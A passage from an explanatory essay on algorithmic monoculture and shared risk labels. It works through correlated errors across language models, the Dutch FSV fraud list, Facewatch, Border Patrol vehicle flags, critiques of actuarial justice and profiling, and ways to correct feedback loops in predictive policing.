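| Half from a shared list, half from each shop's own | 10,000 | 5,388 | 500 |
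| One shared list | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The average is 0.1 refusals per customer in every row. The chance that all ten shops refuse a given honest person is 0.01^10, or one in 100 billion billion, if their lists are independent, and 1% if they share one list. An auditor who visited only one shop would find a 1% error rate in all three cases, and would have to track customers across shops to see the difference.

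Bommasani and colleagues measure homogenisation by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if failures were independent. For two shops that share one list, the ratio is 0.01/(0.01 × 0.01) = 100, and for ten shops it is 10^18. The ratio separates correlation from plain inaccuracy, but it is a poor measure of the scale of the harm. The 1% failure rate is more useful for that.

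The shared list wrongs far fewer people than the independent lists do, and the total harm would be the same if ten refusals were ten times as bad as one. But a person refused by all ten shops can't buy food in the town, while a person refused by only one can walk to the next. If the harm grew with the square of the number of refusals, the shared list would do about nine times as much harm as the independent ones. Sharing also makes correct entries more useful, because the other nine shops can keep out a man who attacked staff in one.

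### Different software with the same errors

The shops could try to avoid this by buying software from different suppliers, though with language models that helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

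Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, but the link with accuracy gives no reason to expect better models to disagree more.

Kim and colleagues also had language models rank real job applicants' résumés, and assumed that each firm would interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75^20, or 0.3%, would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the difference may not all be error.

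Sharing training data can have the same effect. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to predict different things about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. They trained the models either on the same records or on separate records from the same source. Sharing records generally left more people with a wrong prediction from every model, although the models' error rates hardly changed. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only groups could miss it. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed results. In the image tests, models trained from scratch were more likely to fail on the same people than models built on a shared pretrained model.

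Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain when one dataset can still produce models with different errors. If a model gets a particular person wrong with probability q, k models trained on independent data all get that person wrong with probability q^k. When the models share data, training again with new random choices may help if random choices during training caused the error. But if the data include nobody like that person, every model lacks the same evidence.

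Suppose one customer in 1,000 has a medical condition that makes the way they handle goods look suspicious. A random sample of 1,000 customers has a 37% chance of including none of these customers, and all ten shops' models may then flag those customers. Reducing that chance to 1% takes a sample of about 4,600. A false tip on a shared list is even harder to fix, because the list's readers won't learn from retraining that the tip was false.

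### The Dutch tax authority's fraud list

From November 2013 to February 2020, the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, kept a database of fraud warnings called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, or FSV. The authority also paid out housing, healthcare and childcare benefits, so an entry could affect more than someone's taxes. FSV held more than 540,000 warnings about over 270,000 people, including hundreds of children, according to *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), the decision in which the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €3.7 million. Some entries concerned established fraud, so not all of these people were wrongly accused.

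Almost anyone could cause an entry in the FSV. *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), the investigation report by the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, mentions tips from citizens and companies, anonymous crime reports, the police, municipalities and the tax authority's own algorithms. One employee told the regulator that staff received tips like "my neighbour has a big car" and thought nine out of ten were untrue, but looked into them anyway and recorded only that a tip had arrived. For a time, staff in two departments ticked the "fraud" box when nobody had established fraud.

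Many officials then acted on the entries. Staff consulted FSV when they assessed tax returns and benefit claims, collected debts or investigated crimes, and some statistical models of business fraud used its data. Staff also copied parts of it into spreadsheets. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the debt collection department received a monthly export, and that an analyst without access to FSV got a file with all the benefit warnings from 2016 to 2020. The tax authority also passed data to other public bodies and to private parties. For some people, an entry led to the automatic refusal of a payment plan for a benefit debt. One neighbour's tip could contribute to a tax correction, a rejected benefit claim and a refused payment plan, and a later reader might mistake these for three separate signs of trouble.

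The errors also affected some groups more than others. The regulator describes instructions that used foreign nationality to select people for tax checks. Other risk indicators included gifts to mosques and large medicine deductions claimed by people whose surnames ended in "-ić".

People on the list had no working way to get off it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that when an investigation found no fraud, staff generally did not enter the result in FSV, so the suspicion remained. They also did not delete old entries, some from 2000. The Belastingdienst did not tell people they were on the list, even when they asked to see their data. NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist* reported that an anonymous tip from an angry neighbour or jealous ex could be enough for an entry. The Belastingdienst did not finish telling everyone it could reach that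 they had been on the list, and why, until September 2023, three and a half years after FSV was shut down.

### Facewatch and the wrong shopper

The British company Facewatch runs a watchlist similar to the ten shops' shared list. Staff at a subscribing shop can submit a picture of someone they suspect of theft or violence, with an account of what happened. Facewatch shares the entry with other subscribers in the area. Cameras in these shops compare customers' faces with the watchlist and alert staff to a match, and staff then decide whether to watch the person, speak to them or ask them to leave.

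In 2025 the BBC reported that two Home Bargains shops in Greater Manchester had turned away a woman after a facial-recognition entry listed her as having stolen toilet rolls that she had paid for. The cameras had matched her face correctly, but the entry was false, and the second shop acted on it without having seen the supposed theft.

In a case the Guardian reported in February 2026, the mistake came at a later step. Staff at a Sainsbury's in London told a man to leave after a Facewatch alert, but he was not on the watchlist. Sainsbury's blamed staff for approaching the wrong person. The man had to send Facewatch a photograph of himself and a copy of his passport to find out that he was not on the list. People who are wrongly listed can contest the entry with Facewatch, but many will learn of it only when a shop asks them to leave.

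Facewatch advertises an accuracy of 99.98%. This figure measures face matching, so the Manchester alert would count as correct and the mistake by staff in London would not be included at all. Its meaning also depends on whether it is a percentage of customers scanned or of alerts. If it meant one false alert for every 5,000 customers scanned, a million visits would produce 200 false alerts. If one visitor in 10,000 was on the list, there would be about 100 correct alerts, and two thirds of all alerts would be wrong. If it meant that 99.98% of alerts identified the right face, only one alert in 5,000 would be wrong. Either way, the figure would not measure how many people on the list had stolen anything.

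### Vehicles that the US Border Patrol flags

In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol was monitoring the journeys of millions of drivers across the country. Cameras record number plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles whose origin, destination or route looks suspicious. Border Patrol agents may then ask local police to stop the vehicle. The police often cite a minor traffic offence, such as speeding or an air freshener hanging in the driver's view, then question the driver and search the car.

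The label comes from an algorithm and the agents who read its results, so no neighbour or shopkeeper has to accuse anyone. Officers from any local force along the road may then act on the label. In one case, Texas sheriff's deputies spent more than an hour searching the vehicle of a Houston man on an overnight business trip and found nothing.

A driver who knows only about the air freshener has no reason to contest a flag. Former officials told the Associated Press that the agency had tried to keep the programme out of police reports and court documents, which makes it harder for a court to correct a mistake. If the algorithm doesn't learn from fruitless searches, it could go on flagging a driver whose work requires an unusual route for as long as he has the job.

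This differs from the place-based policing described earlier because the flag follows the vehicle from one area to another. Police forces that have no contact with each other could stop the same driver, and their separate records would then seem to confirm one another.

### The argument that monoculture harms people

According to Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote *Picking on the Same Person*, holds that people whom every employer screens out could reasonably reject that system if a cheap alternative would leave fewer people in their position. Creel suggests that each firm could add some randomness to its screening.

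Human prejudice also shuts people out, but it is less uniform than a single algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant rejected by one of those firms still had a better chance elsewhere.

Monoculture can also harm the decision-makers. Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse two firms that each hire one person, in random order, from the same candidates. Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each ranking comes from a standard random model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies the ranking's probability by a constant factor below 1. The factor is 0.5 for each firm's own recruiter and 0.46 for a shared algorithm, which makes the algorithm slightly more accurate.

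| | Both use their own recruiters | Both use the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the first hire | 7.14 | 7.36 |
| Average value of the second hire | 5.27 | 5.00 |
| Total | 12.41 | 12.36 |

With the shared algorithm, the second firm has to take the runner-up from the same ranking, whereas a separate recruiter would assess the remaining candidates afresh. Each firm does better by choosing the algorithm whatever the other does, but when both choose it, they are slightly worse off together than if both had used recruiters. The loss in this example is less than half a percent, which is little cause for alarm, but it is a reason to doubt that a more accurate shared tool must improve decisions.

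### The reply that the harm is overstated

Hedden and Raghavan argue that the worry about exclusion rests on a numerical mistake. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Under a shared algorithm, someone rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because the first firm's runner-up becomes the next firm's top candidate. Separate algorithms can also exclude someone they all rate highly. If each ranks her second to a different favourite, every firm may hire somebody else.

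They are equally sceptical of the claim that separate algorithms are fairer because they give more people a chance. Suppose two candidates deserve chances of 90% and 10%. A shared ranking that gives them 100% and 0% is closer to what they deserve than a system that gives them 50% each.

Some evidence suggests that a shared model can benefit some applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm fills one place and each applicant accepts one offer. Applicants who found a job got one they liked more, on average, when all firms used the same language model, because the strongest applicants received several offers and could choose. Sending 30 applications instead of one made applicants about twice as likely to find a job when firms shared a model, but seven times as likely when firms chose at random. A shared model therefore reduces the disadvantage for people who can't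 apply to many firms.

Competition may also limit the damage. Hedden and Raghavan describe a result in which letting employers choose freely between shared and independent rankings can at most halve the total value of the people hired, and usually reduces it much less. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

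Hedden and Raghavan find the loss of exploration a more convincing objection. In their model, people repeatedly choose whichever of two options has the better record. They prove that, over a long enough period, a society with one shared record is more likely to end up favoring the worse option than a society with several separate records. This is the hot stove effect in a larger group, and it applies directly to a shared ban on a customer, because no shop can see her pay for her groceries if none of them lets her in. They point out that large online platforms deliberately try uncertain options, but a ban that every shop enforces leaves no room for that.

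### Which premises hold in these cases

Much of the reply depends on the number of places being fixed, which is not guaranteed even in hiring. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, study firms that see the same scores and have limited time for interviews. Suppose two firms can interview one applicant each, and the top two applicants have an 80% and a 70% chance of passing. If both firms interview the top applicant, they will make 0.8 hires between them on average, but if they interview different applicants they will make 1.5. Firms therefore have a reason to choose different applicants, but to do so they need to know whom their competitors are interviewing, and they can hardly work that out from their own records.

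Shops have no fixed number of places, so they can serve all 100,000 honest customers, and refusing one doesn't make room for another. Hedden and Raghavan concede the point for goods like this. They give the example of film awards, where every jury could give its prize to the same actor. They expect competition to make the juries choose different winners, because nobody would keep watching ceremonies that all had the same one. A shop has much less reason to depart from the shared list. It loses only one customer's spending when it trusts a wrong entry, and it can't tell which entries are wrong.

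The Dutch case fits the reply even less well. A payment plan for one family does not take a plan away from another, and nobody can move their debts to another tax authority. Hedden and Raghavan also assume that any decent algorithm will change its ranking when a person's record changes, but FSV kept suspicions that the authority's staff had investigated and found groundless.

Traffic stops are closer to the hiring model, because officers have time for only so many. A flag may therefore change whom they stop without increasing the total. But stopping one innocent driver ten times is probably worse than stopping ten innocent drivers once each, for the same reason that ten refusals are worse than one. Hedden and Raghavan leave criminal justice to future work, so their argument is not a defence of such flags.

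They also suggest that a single system makes discrimination easier to detect, and the Dutch case does support this. The regulator could examine a copy of the whole FSV database, and the tax authority could write to the people in it, which would have been almost impossible with private notes in hundreds of offices. But the tax authority shut FSV down only after journalists started asking about it, and by then staff had exported many entries to spreadsheets that nobody was tracking.

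Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a monoculture can outperform separate systems if it combines their information. The ten shops could do this by sharing their suspicions but banning a customer only if several shops had independently flagged her. If each shop still had a 1% error rate, requiring two flags would wrongly ban about 427 of the 100,000 honest customers from every shop, and requiring three would ban about 11, compared with 1,000 under the original shared list. However, under the three-flag rule, a real thief could steal from two shops before the third report led to a ban. Each shop would also have to judge for itself, because copied flags would again count the same judgment more than once.

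## The critique of actuarial justice and the replies to it

Many of the labels described so far did harm because they were wrong. Some legal scholars and sociologists object to the actuarial method even when the statistics are right. In this method, people's behaviour is predicted from group traits, and the predictions are used to decide whom to search, watch or punish. These critics wrote about American police forces, courts and parole boards, but a fleet that treats people according to a stored risk score uses the same method.

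### Managing groups instead of judging individuals

*The Ideological Effects of Actuarial Practices* (Simon, 1988) starts from insurance and school tests rather than crime. A factory that drills its slow workers until they keep up is trying to change them, while a car insurer just charges bad drivers more. Simon argues that large organisations have moved towards the insurer's approach because changing people is expensive and provokes resistance. A delivery company acts like the insurer if it routes its robots away from Mill Street without asking why people there kick them.

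Simon is mainly concerned with how actuarial practices affect the people they classify, and he concludes that these practices "unmake" people. In the nineteenth century, doctors and lawmakers classified homosexual people as a type that needed control. The classification was oppressive, but it also described a shared identity, and a liberation movement later formed around it. Actuarial categories seldom allow such a movement. Researchers might identify "high-rate offenders" by signs such as an arrest before age 16 and two years of unemployment, but the people who match have no common history and mostly don't know each other.

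This worry applies more to some risk labels than to others. People whom a model marks as risky because of their building type and delivery times may never learn that they form a group, whereas the residents of Mill Street can meet and complain together.

Simon's central example is a pension plan at the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, which made female employees pay in more than men because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistic but struck down the plan in 1978 as sex discrimination. Equal payments would let women as a group get more out of the plan than men, but unequal payments charged each woman extra for years she might not live to see. The case shows that an accurate average doesn't settle whether fairness should be judged by group or by individual. It also helped the women that the plan used sex, a category that everyone recognised and the law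 already protected.

Simon and the legal scholar Malcolm Feeley applied these ideas to criminal justice in *The New Penology* (1992) and *Actuarial Justice* (1994). *History, Race, and Prediction* (Gross 2008) quotes their claim that the language of probability and risk was replacing that of diagnosis and retribution. Under the older aim of rehabilitation, a parolee who commits another crime counts as a failure. Under the new approach, officials expect a certain number of such crimes and try to manage them efficiently. They therefore favour incapacitation, keeping risky people in prison so that they cannot offend outside, whether or not they change.

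*The new penology* (Slingeneyer, 2007) explains that under actuarial justice, officials treat crime as a normal risk, like illness or unemployment, and care less about what one person did than about the crime rate of his group. Feeley and Simon connected this with the idea of an underclass, people whom officials regard as permanently poor and collectively dangerous. Officials then see helping them return to society as a waste of money, and surveillance and exclusion as cheap alternatives.

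### How far the shift went

Feeley and Simon were describing a trend, and they later decided they had overestimated parts of it. Simon had already admitted in 1988 that actuarial methods had made little progress in the penal system, where sentences were getting longer. By 2003, according to Slingeneyer, they thought the new penology had caught on among experts but not among politicians, journalists or the public, who still saw crime as a moral matter.

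They went further in a 2018 interview, which Zysman and Sicardi (2019) published as *¿Una justicia actuarial?* Simon said one of their biggest mistakes was to overrate selective incapacitation, a proposal to reserve long sentences for offenders classified as high-risk by statistical methods. Many states instead passed "three strikes" laws, which impose very long sentences on repeat offenders. Simon called these laws completely non-actuarial because they let prosecutors decide who was dangerous without any evidence. Even in California, which scores every prisoner's risk, he said the release of people serving life sentences depended more on whether they showed remorse than on their risk scores.

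The tools did spread. Sapir (2008), in *Against Prevention?*, reports that only two states used prediction instruments in parole decisions until the mid-1970s, but that 28 did by 2004, or 72% of those that still had an active parole system. Collins (2018), in *Punishing Risk*, writes that risk assessments influence where police patrol, who gets bail and how prisons operate, and that they had recently entered sentencing. Feeley said in the interview that actuarial justice had been fairly dormant for 20 or 25 years and was returning under the more attractive name of algorithms.

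These findings are compatible, because officials can use a risk score and still describe the sentence as deserved. Feeley compared these officials to people who speak two languages and switch between them without noticing.

Feeley also described how New York's bail tools gave no recommendation when they lacked data about a defendant, which judges in practice treated as advice against release. More sophisticated models needed more data, so more defendants had gaps in their files and more stayed in jail. Any fleet with a shared store would make the same mistake if it avoided every street without a safety record.

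### Profiling can catch more offenders and still raise crime

Harcourt's *Against Prediction* (2007) is the best-known attack on actuarial methods. In its first argument, the book accepts that one group commits more crime than another but questions whether searching that group more would reduce total crime.

Harcourt criticises an economic model by Knowles, Persico and Todd. In the model, police search whichever group yields more contraband, and its members respond by carrying less, until searches of every group succeed equally often. Barnes (2008) points out in *Against Judgment* that these police are maximising their hit rate, the share of searches that find something. Harcourt argues that their job is instead to reduce crime.

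The two goals can conflict because police have limited time, so if they search one group more, they must search the other less. The result depends on elasticity, which here means the percentage by which offending falls when the chance of a search rises by 1%. People with few legal ways to earn money may respond little to extra searches, while people in the other group may notice the lower risk and offend more.

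Suppose a city has 20,000 people in group A, 10% of whom carry contraband, and 80,000 in group B, 5% of whom do. Police make 10,000 searches and at first search 10% of each group. They then direct 60% of the searches at group A, so they search 30% of group A and 5% of group B.

In the table's middle column, group A's offending rate falls by 0.05 percentage points for each extra point of searching, and group B's rises by 0.2 points for each one-point cut in searching. The last column swaps the two figures.

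| | Equal search rates | Profiling, group A responds weakly | Profiling, group A responds strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders in group A | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Offenders in group B | 4,000 | 4,800 | 4,200 |
| All offenders | 6,000 | 6,600 | 5,400 |
| Offenders caught | 600 | 780 | 570 |

When group A responds weakly, police catch 30% more offenders, but the number of offenders also rises by 10%. When it responds strongly, police catch 5% fewer offenders, but crime falls by 10%. Judging the policy by the number of offenders caught would therefore give the wrong conclusion in both cases.

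The number of offenders that one extra search deters is

elasticity × offending rate / search rate

Moving a search from group B to group A raises crime if this figure is higher for B. At the start, both groups have the same search rate but A's offending rate is twice as high, so crime rises only if B's elasticity is more than twice A's. A slightly lower elasticity in the profiled group is therefore not enough to raise crime. Once police search 30% of group A and 5% of group B, with offending rates still near 10% and 5%, moving another search to A would raise crime if B's elasticity were more than about a third of A's.

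Shalizi (2007), in *Harcourt contra divinationem*, largely endorses the argument and stresses that because the majority is the larger group, more people can react to the lower risk. But taking the same number of searches away from a larger group lowers each member's risk by less. In the example, these effects cancel out.

The critique's weakest point is that nobody knows the elasticities, meaning how much each group's offending responds to policing. Harcourt admits this, as Moskos notes in a review of *Against Prediction*. Shalizi concludes that there is no reason to think profiling helps in any controversial case, though it does make sense in obvious ones, such as focusing on men when trying to prevent rape. Without knowing the elasticities, there is also no reason to think profiling makes crime worse in any particular city. Harcourt has shown that supporters of profiling need evidence about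 deterrence, which a high hit rate doesn't provide.

Moskos doubts that offenders calculate this way. If police stop more Black drug couriers, the wholesaler will probably send more couriers, and because the drug trade is racially segregated, white people won't simply take their place. This weakens the prediction that crime will rise, but it also weakens the case for profiling. If couriers don't respond to searches, extra searches won't deter them, and if the wholesaler replaces everyone the police arrest, the arrests won't do much either.

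Barnes regards the argument as a criticism of police who pursue the wrong goal, not of prediction itself. Margalioth (2008), in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective*, likewise argues that actuarial methods have no theoretical flaw if police implement them properly. For a police force that wants less crime, proper implementation would mean searching where searches deter most. In the middle column, that is group B, which has the lower offending rate. Targeting group B would still be profiling, but few defenders of profiling have that kind in mind.

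### The ratchet

Harcourt's second argument is that profiling reinforces itself. He calls this the ratchet effect, after a tool that turns in only one direction. In the same city, group A makes up 20% of the population and commits a third of the offences. Suppose police direct 60% of their searches at group A and offending rates don't change. Out of 1,000 searches, 600 in group A find 60 offenders and 400 in group B find 20, so group A makes up 75% of those caught. If police then match their searches to that figure, and keep doing so, the gap between group A's share of those caught and its share of offences widens in every round.

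| Round | Group A's share of searches | Its share of those caught | Its share of offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 75% | 33% |
| 2 | 75% | 86% | 33% |
| 3 | 86% | 92% | 33% |
| 4 | 92% | 96% | 33% |

The ratio of group A's share to group B's doubles each time, because group A's members offend at twice the rate. The ratchet would operate even if police had started fairly. If group A received 20% of the searches, it would make up 33% of those caught, which is its true share of offences. If police then kept matching searches to its latest share of those caught, that share would rise to 50%, then 67% and 80%. If both groups offended at the same rate, the original 60% would on average stay at 60%, as in the urn model of patrols.

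Harcourt worries about what happens when people read the last rows of this table as facts about group A. Prisons fill with its members, the public connects the group with crime, and employers and neighbours may act on that belief. Gross quotes him describing criminal profiling as "a self-confirming prophecy". In the example, the prophecy comes true only in the records, because group A's behaviour never changes.

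Margalioth objects to two of the assumptions. One is that searches deter nobody. If group A responds strongly, as in the last column of the earlier table, its offending rate falls as police search it more. When group A gets 67% of the searches, searches of both groups succeed about 5.3% of the time. Police who noticed this would have no reason to shift more searches to group A, and the ratchet would stop.

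Margalioth also argues that Harcourt's police make an obvious logical mistake by raising group A's share of searches after each round, as if the results showed that the group offends more than they had thought. Barnes explains that the ratchet depends on police ignoring the bias in their sample, which they could correct by dividing the number of offenders found by the number of searches. In the first round, they find 60 offenders in 600 searches of group A (10%) and 20 in 400 searches of the other group (5%). In the second, they find 75 in 750 and 12.5 in 250, which are the same rates, so they have no reason to raise group A's share again.

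This correction removes the false evidence but doesn't necessarily make policing more equal. If police know the true rates and want to catch as many offenders as possible, and their searches deter nobody, they should search only group A from the first day. Everyone they caught would then come from a group that commits one third of the offences, an even more lopsided result than the mistake produces. Margalioth argues that Harcourt's gradual increase makes no sense on these assumptions.

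Harcourt replied to three of his critics in *A Reader's Companion to Against Prediction* (2008) and, according to Barnes, acknowledged that the ratchet is inconsistent with rational behaviour. The ratchet is therefore best understood as what happens when institutions handle data badly, as they often do. Police databases list crimes and arrests, so a forecasting system trained on them may have no count of the searches that found nothing.

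Part of the complaint still applies even if police do the arithmetic correctly. Harcourt holds that people who commit the same crime should face the same chance of being caught, whatever their race, sex or class. In the first round, an offender in group A has a 30% chance of being searched and an offender in group B has a 5% chance. This difference violates his principle before any ratchet effect begins.

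### Punishing people for what they may do

Harcourt also argues that prediction has changed what people think punishment is for. If punishment is retribution, a sentence should depend on what the offender did and how much he was to blame. Prediction tools rely heavily on criminal records because they are easy to measure and help forecast future crime. In Harcourt's view, as courts and parole boards adopted these tools, the likelihood of another offence began to replace the seriousness of the last one as the basis for punishment. This happened because the technique was available, without anyone first showing that it was just.

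Courts may give repeat offenders longer sentences for reasons other than prediction. Sapir notes that someone who breaks the law again after a conviction may be more blameworthy, or may need a stronger deterrent. But both justifications assume that a record shows how often a person has offended, when it also depends on how closely police were watching. In the example, 30% of group A's offenders would get a record and 5% of group B's. If a court later added a year to the sentence of anyone with a record, regardless of group, offenders from group A would serve about 110 extra days on average for the same second offence, compared with 18 for group B.

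Barnes accepts that people tend to value what they can measure, but blames their judgement. A careful modeller first decides what matters and then remembers what the model leaves out. Barnes's advice is good, but it is easier to follow for someone who builds a model than for a judge who receives only its score. Feeley pointed out that at least one state's supreme court had allowed a company to keep the workings of its risk model secret.

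Sapir thinks Harcourt's critique doesn't go far enough, because it covers only statistical methods and not clinical ones, in which an expert such as a psychiatrist assesses the person. When a psychiatrist calls a prisoner dangerous because of an antisocial disorder, the judgement also rests on how often people with that disorder offend. By Sapir's account, Harcourt agreed that the same criticisms could apply to clinical methods, and said he had focused on actuarial tools to answer the strongest case for prediction.

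Sapir's deeper objection is to incapacitation. If prediction works, keeping likely reoffenders in prison longer will prevent some crimes, but Sapir gives two reasons to reject the practice. Longer sentences for young or unemployed people, or for those who grew up with a single parent, punish them for who they are. And if danger alone justified prison, the state would have no reason to wait for a crime and could test the whole population. Sapir adds that governments use incapacitation to avoid dealing with the causes of crime, such as a lack of jobs, schooling and drug treatment.

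Harcourt allows a possible exception for terrorists, serial killers and child molesters, because preventing their crimes may outweigh the social harm of a ratchet. Sapir accepts this only in part. The exception makes sense for the ratchet argument, which is about social harm, but if punishing people on the basis of predictions is unjust in principle, it is unjust to murderers too. The exception could also spread to other crimes, since governments have declared war on drug trafficking and drunk driving as well.

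Harcourt proposes to stop predicting, choose whom to search at random, and remove forecasts of dangerousness from sentencing and parole. Barnes doubts this is possible, because someone must still decide which roads to patrol and which crimes to look for. Random searches might also violate the constitutional rule that police need some level of suspicion or the person's consent. Moskos adds that randomness changes little for officers in a neighbourhood where everyone belongs to the same minority. Barnes would keep profiling but have highway police choose drivers at random on some days, which would reveal the true offending rates and the elasticities that Harcourt says are missing.

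### When the statistics are accurate

Almost every judgement about a stranger relies on experience of other people, so the common complaint that police should treat people as individuals is less helpful than it sounds. Gross describes how the legal scholar Frederick Schauer welcomes the use of generalisations and thinks the problem with racial profiling is race, not profiling. Harcourt takes the opposite view in *Henry Louis Gates and Racial Profiling* (Harcourt, 2009), where he compares race to the canary that warns miners of poisoned air. Racial profiling troubles people most, but he sees it as a sign of a wider problem with statistical discrimination.

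Gross finds it impossible to separate the two. Ernest Burgess, the Chicago sociologist who pioneered parole prediction in the 1920s and 1930s, also worked with a leading theorist of race relations. Most early prediction models included race as a factor, and Barnes notes that California still used it as one of four factors in a parole instrument in the 1970s. Gross argues that the association of Black people with crime goes back to slavery and its aftermath, and that the ratchet reinforced it.

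Her history also shows that decisions made without statistics can be just as racially biased. In Alabama in 1940, nearly twice as many Black prisoners as white ones won parole, because white employers wrote to the parole boards asking for farm hands and servants.

The most plausible defence of racial profiling applies only when a group commits more of a certain crime, extra searches reduce that crime, and officers are polite and don't abuse their power. An innocent person who is searched then loses a few minutes, while other people, often from the same group, escape serious harm. Defenders can also argue that much of the hurt comes from racism elsewhere in society, which would remain if the searches stopped, so the searches themselves may add only a little.

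This defence is strongest when the precaution is light, the danger is severe and someone has measured the benefit. It is weak for drug searches on a highway, because nobody knows how they affect crime. The burden on innocent people also accumulates. If police in the example repeated their searches every month, an innocent member of group A could expect 3.6 searches a year and an innocent member of group B 0.6. Nine out of ten searches of group A would still find nothing. If racism elsewhere makes each search more painful, that seems a reason to search its victims less rather than to discount their pain.

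Actuarial methods are harder to defend in sentencing than in searches, because the burden is years in prison instead of minutes at the roadside. Starr (2013), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, argues that sentences based on demographic and socioeconomic predictors violate the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Even a modest statistical difference can have large effects in sentencing. Simon remarked in the 2018 interview that if about 30% of the people in a "high-risk" category are arrested again before trial, 70% are not. The rating also brings extra attention, which leads to more arrests.

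For a delivery fleet, the size of the burden matters in the same way. Slowing down near every bus shelter places almost no burden on anyone. Locking the lid whenever someone from group A approaches is a small insult that the same people receive repeatedly, and closing their accounts would be worse. An accurate statistic could justify slowing down without justifying the other two measures.

### When a fleet stores the labels

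Harcourt's point about elasticity applies to a fleet only if what the fleet looks for can respond to the searches. Gas leaks don't become more frequent because robots are searching for them elsewhere. Thieves might steal more if they are searched less, and sharing a label makes the drop in searches easier for them to notice. Suppose 100 security robots carried out the searches in the example. If one of them started profiling group A, the search rate for group B would fall from 10% to 9.95%, and about eight more of its members would offend. If all 100 followed the same label, the rate would fall to 5% and about 800 more would offend.

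The argument about just punishment doesn't apply directly, since a delivery company isn't sentencing anyone. But a shared label can drift from one purpose to another, much as Harcourt describes. In the Dutch tax authority's fraud database, a tip that might have justified a closer look at a tax return could also lead to the refusal of a payment plan. A reader who finds a warning in a shared store may use it simply because it is there.

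Sharing matters most for the ratchet effect. Margalioth's reply depends on police knowing how much they searched each group, but a fleet's shared store may hold only the incidents, or only the verdict. Suppose it lists 60 incidents for group A and 20 for group B, after 1,000 searches that nobody counted by group. The same totals could come from cities with very different offending rates and search patterns.

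| Searches of A and B | Offending rate in A | Offending rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| 600 and 400 | 10% | 5% |
| 750 and 250 | 8% | 8% |
| 900 and 100 | 6.7% | 20% |

Incident counts alone don't show whether group A is twice as likely to offend as group B, equally likely, or only a third as likely. Harcourt's police could have avoided their mistake by checking their own logs for the number of searches. A robot that reads "60 incidents" or "high risk" in the shared store did not make most of the searches itself, and it cannot calculate the rate of incidents per search without knowing how many were made.

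## Correcting the evidence with test visits, weights and visit counts

The easiest correction is to record every visit, including those where nothing happened, so that the fleet can compare incident rates instead of incident counts.

Visit counts also show how little a fleet may know about a street. A street with no incidents in 100 visits and one with none in 1,000 both have a recorded rate of zero. As a rule of thumb, after n visits without an incident, the true rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). This upper limit is 3% for the first street and 0.3% for the second.

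The visits are not a random sample, because the fleet decides where to go from what it has already seen. But Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, proved that an insurer choosing which claims to investigate can update its estimates with Bayes' rule as if it had picked the claims at random, provided that its choices depend only on what is already in its records. The proof would not cover a dispatcher who sends robots down Mill Street only when he can see that it is quiet, unless he also records what he saw. Even an insurer that updates correctly learns little about the kinds of claim it never investigates.

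### Discarding incidents where patrols are frequent

Some forecasting programs accept only a list of incidents, so a city can't add visit counts to them. Ensign and colleagues instead propose that the system discard some of the discovered incidents from the list, and discard more of them in districts that get more patrols.

In their urn model of two districts, the repair takes one extra step. After a discovery, the system draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two draws have different colours. As before, z is North's share of the balls, and a and b are the incident rates in North and South. A patrol discovers an incident in North with probability z × a, and the system keeps it with probability 1 − z. The expected additions in each round are therefore

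North: z × a × (1 − z)

South: (1 − z) × b × z

Both contain the factor z(1 − z), so their ratio is always a to b, however lopsided the record has become. The table shows the average result of 1,000 patrols when 900 go to North and 100 to South. The system keeps 10% of the incidents from North and 90% of those from South.

| True rates in North and South | Incidents discovered | Incidents kept |
|---|---|---|
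| 10% and 10% | 90 and 10 | 9 and 9 |
| 20% and 10% | 180 and 10 | 18 and 9 |
| 10% and 20% | 90 and 20 | 9 and 18 |

Over time, North's share of the record therefore moves towards the correct one, a/(a + b).

Ensign and colleagues tested the repair on the Oakland drug data that Lum and Isaac had used. The urn started with 609 incidents from the area with the most and seven from an area chosen at random, although estimated drug use justified sending only 61% of patrols to the first area. Without the repair, the simulated police ended up going there all the time, but with it, the split settled at about that share. The repair also worked on PredPol's algorithm, whose forecasts remained noisy but fluctuated around the correct split. The researchers only had to filter the incidents that went into the program, not change the program itself.

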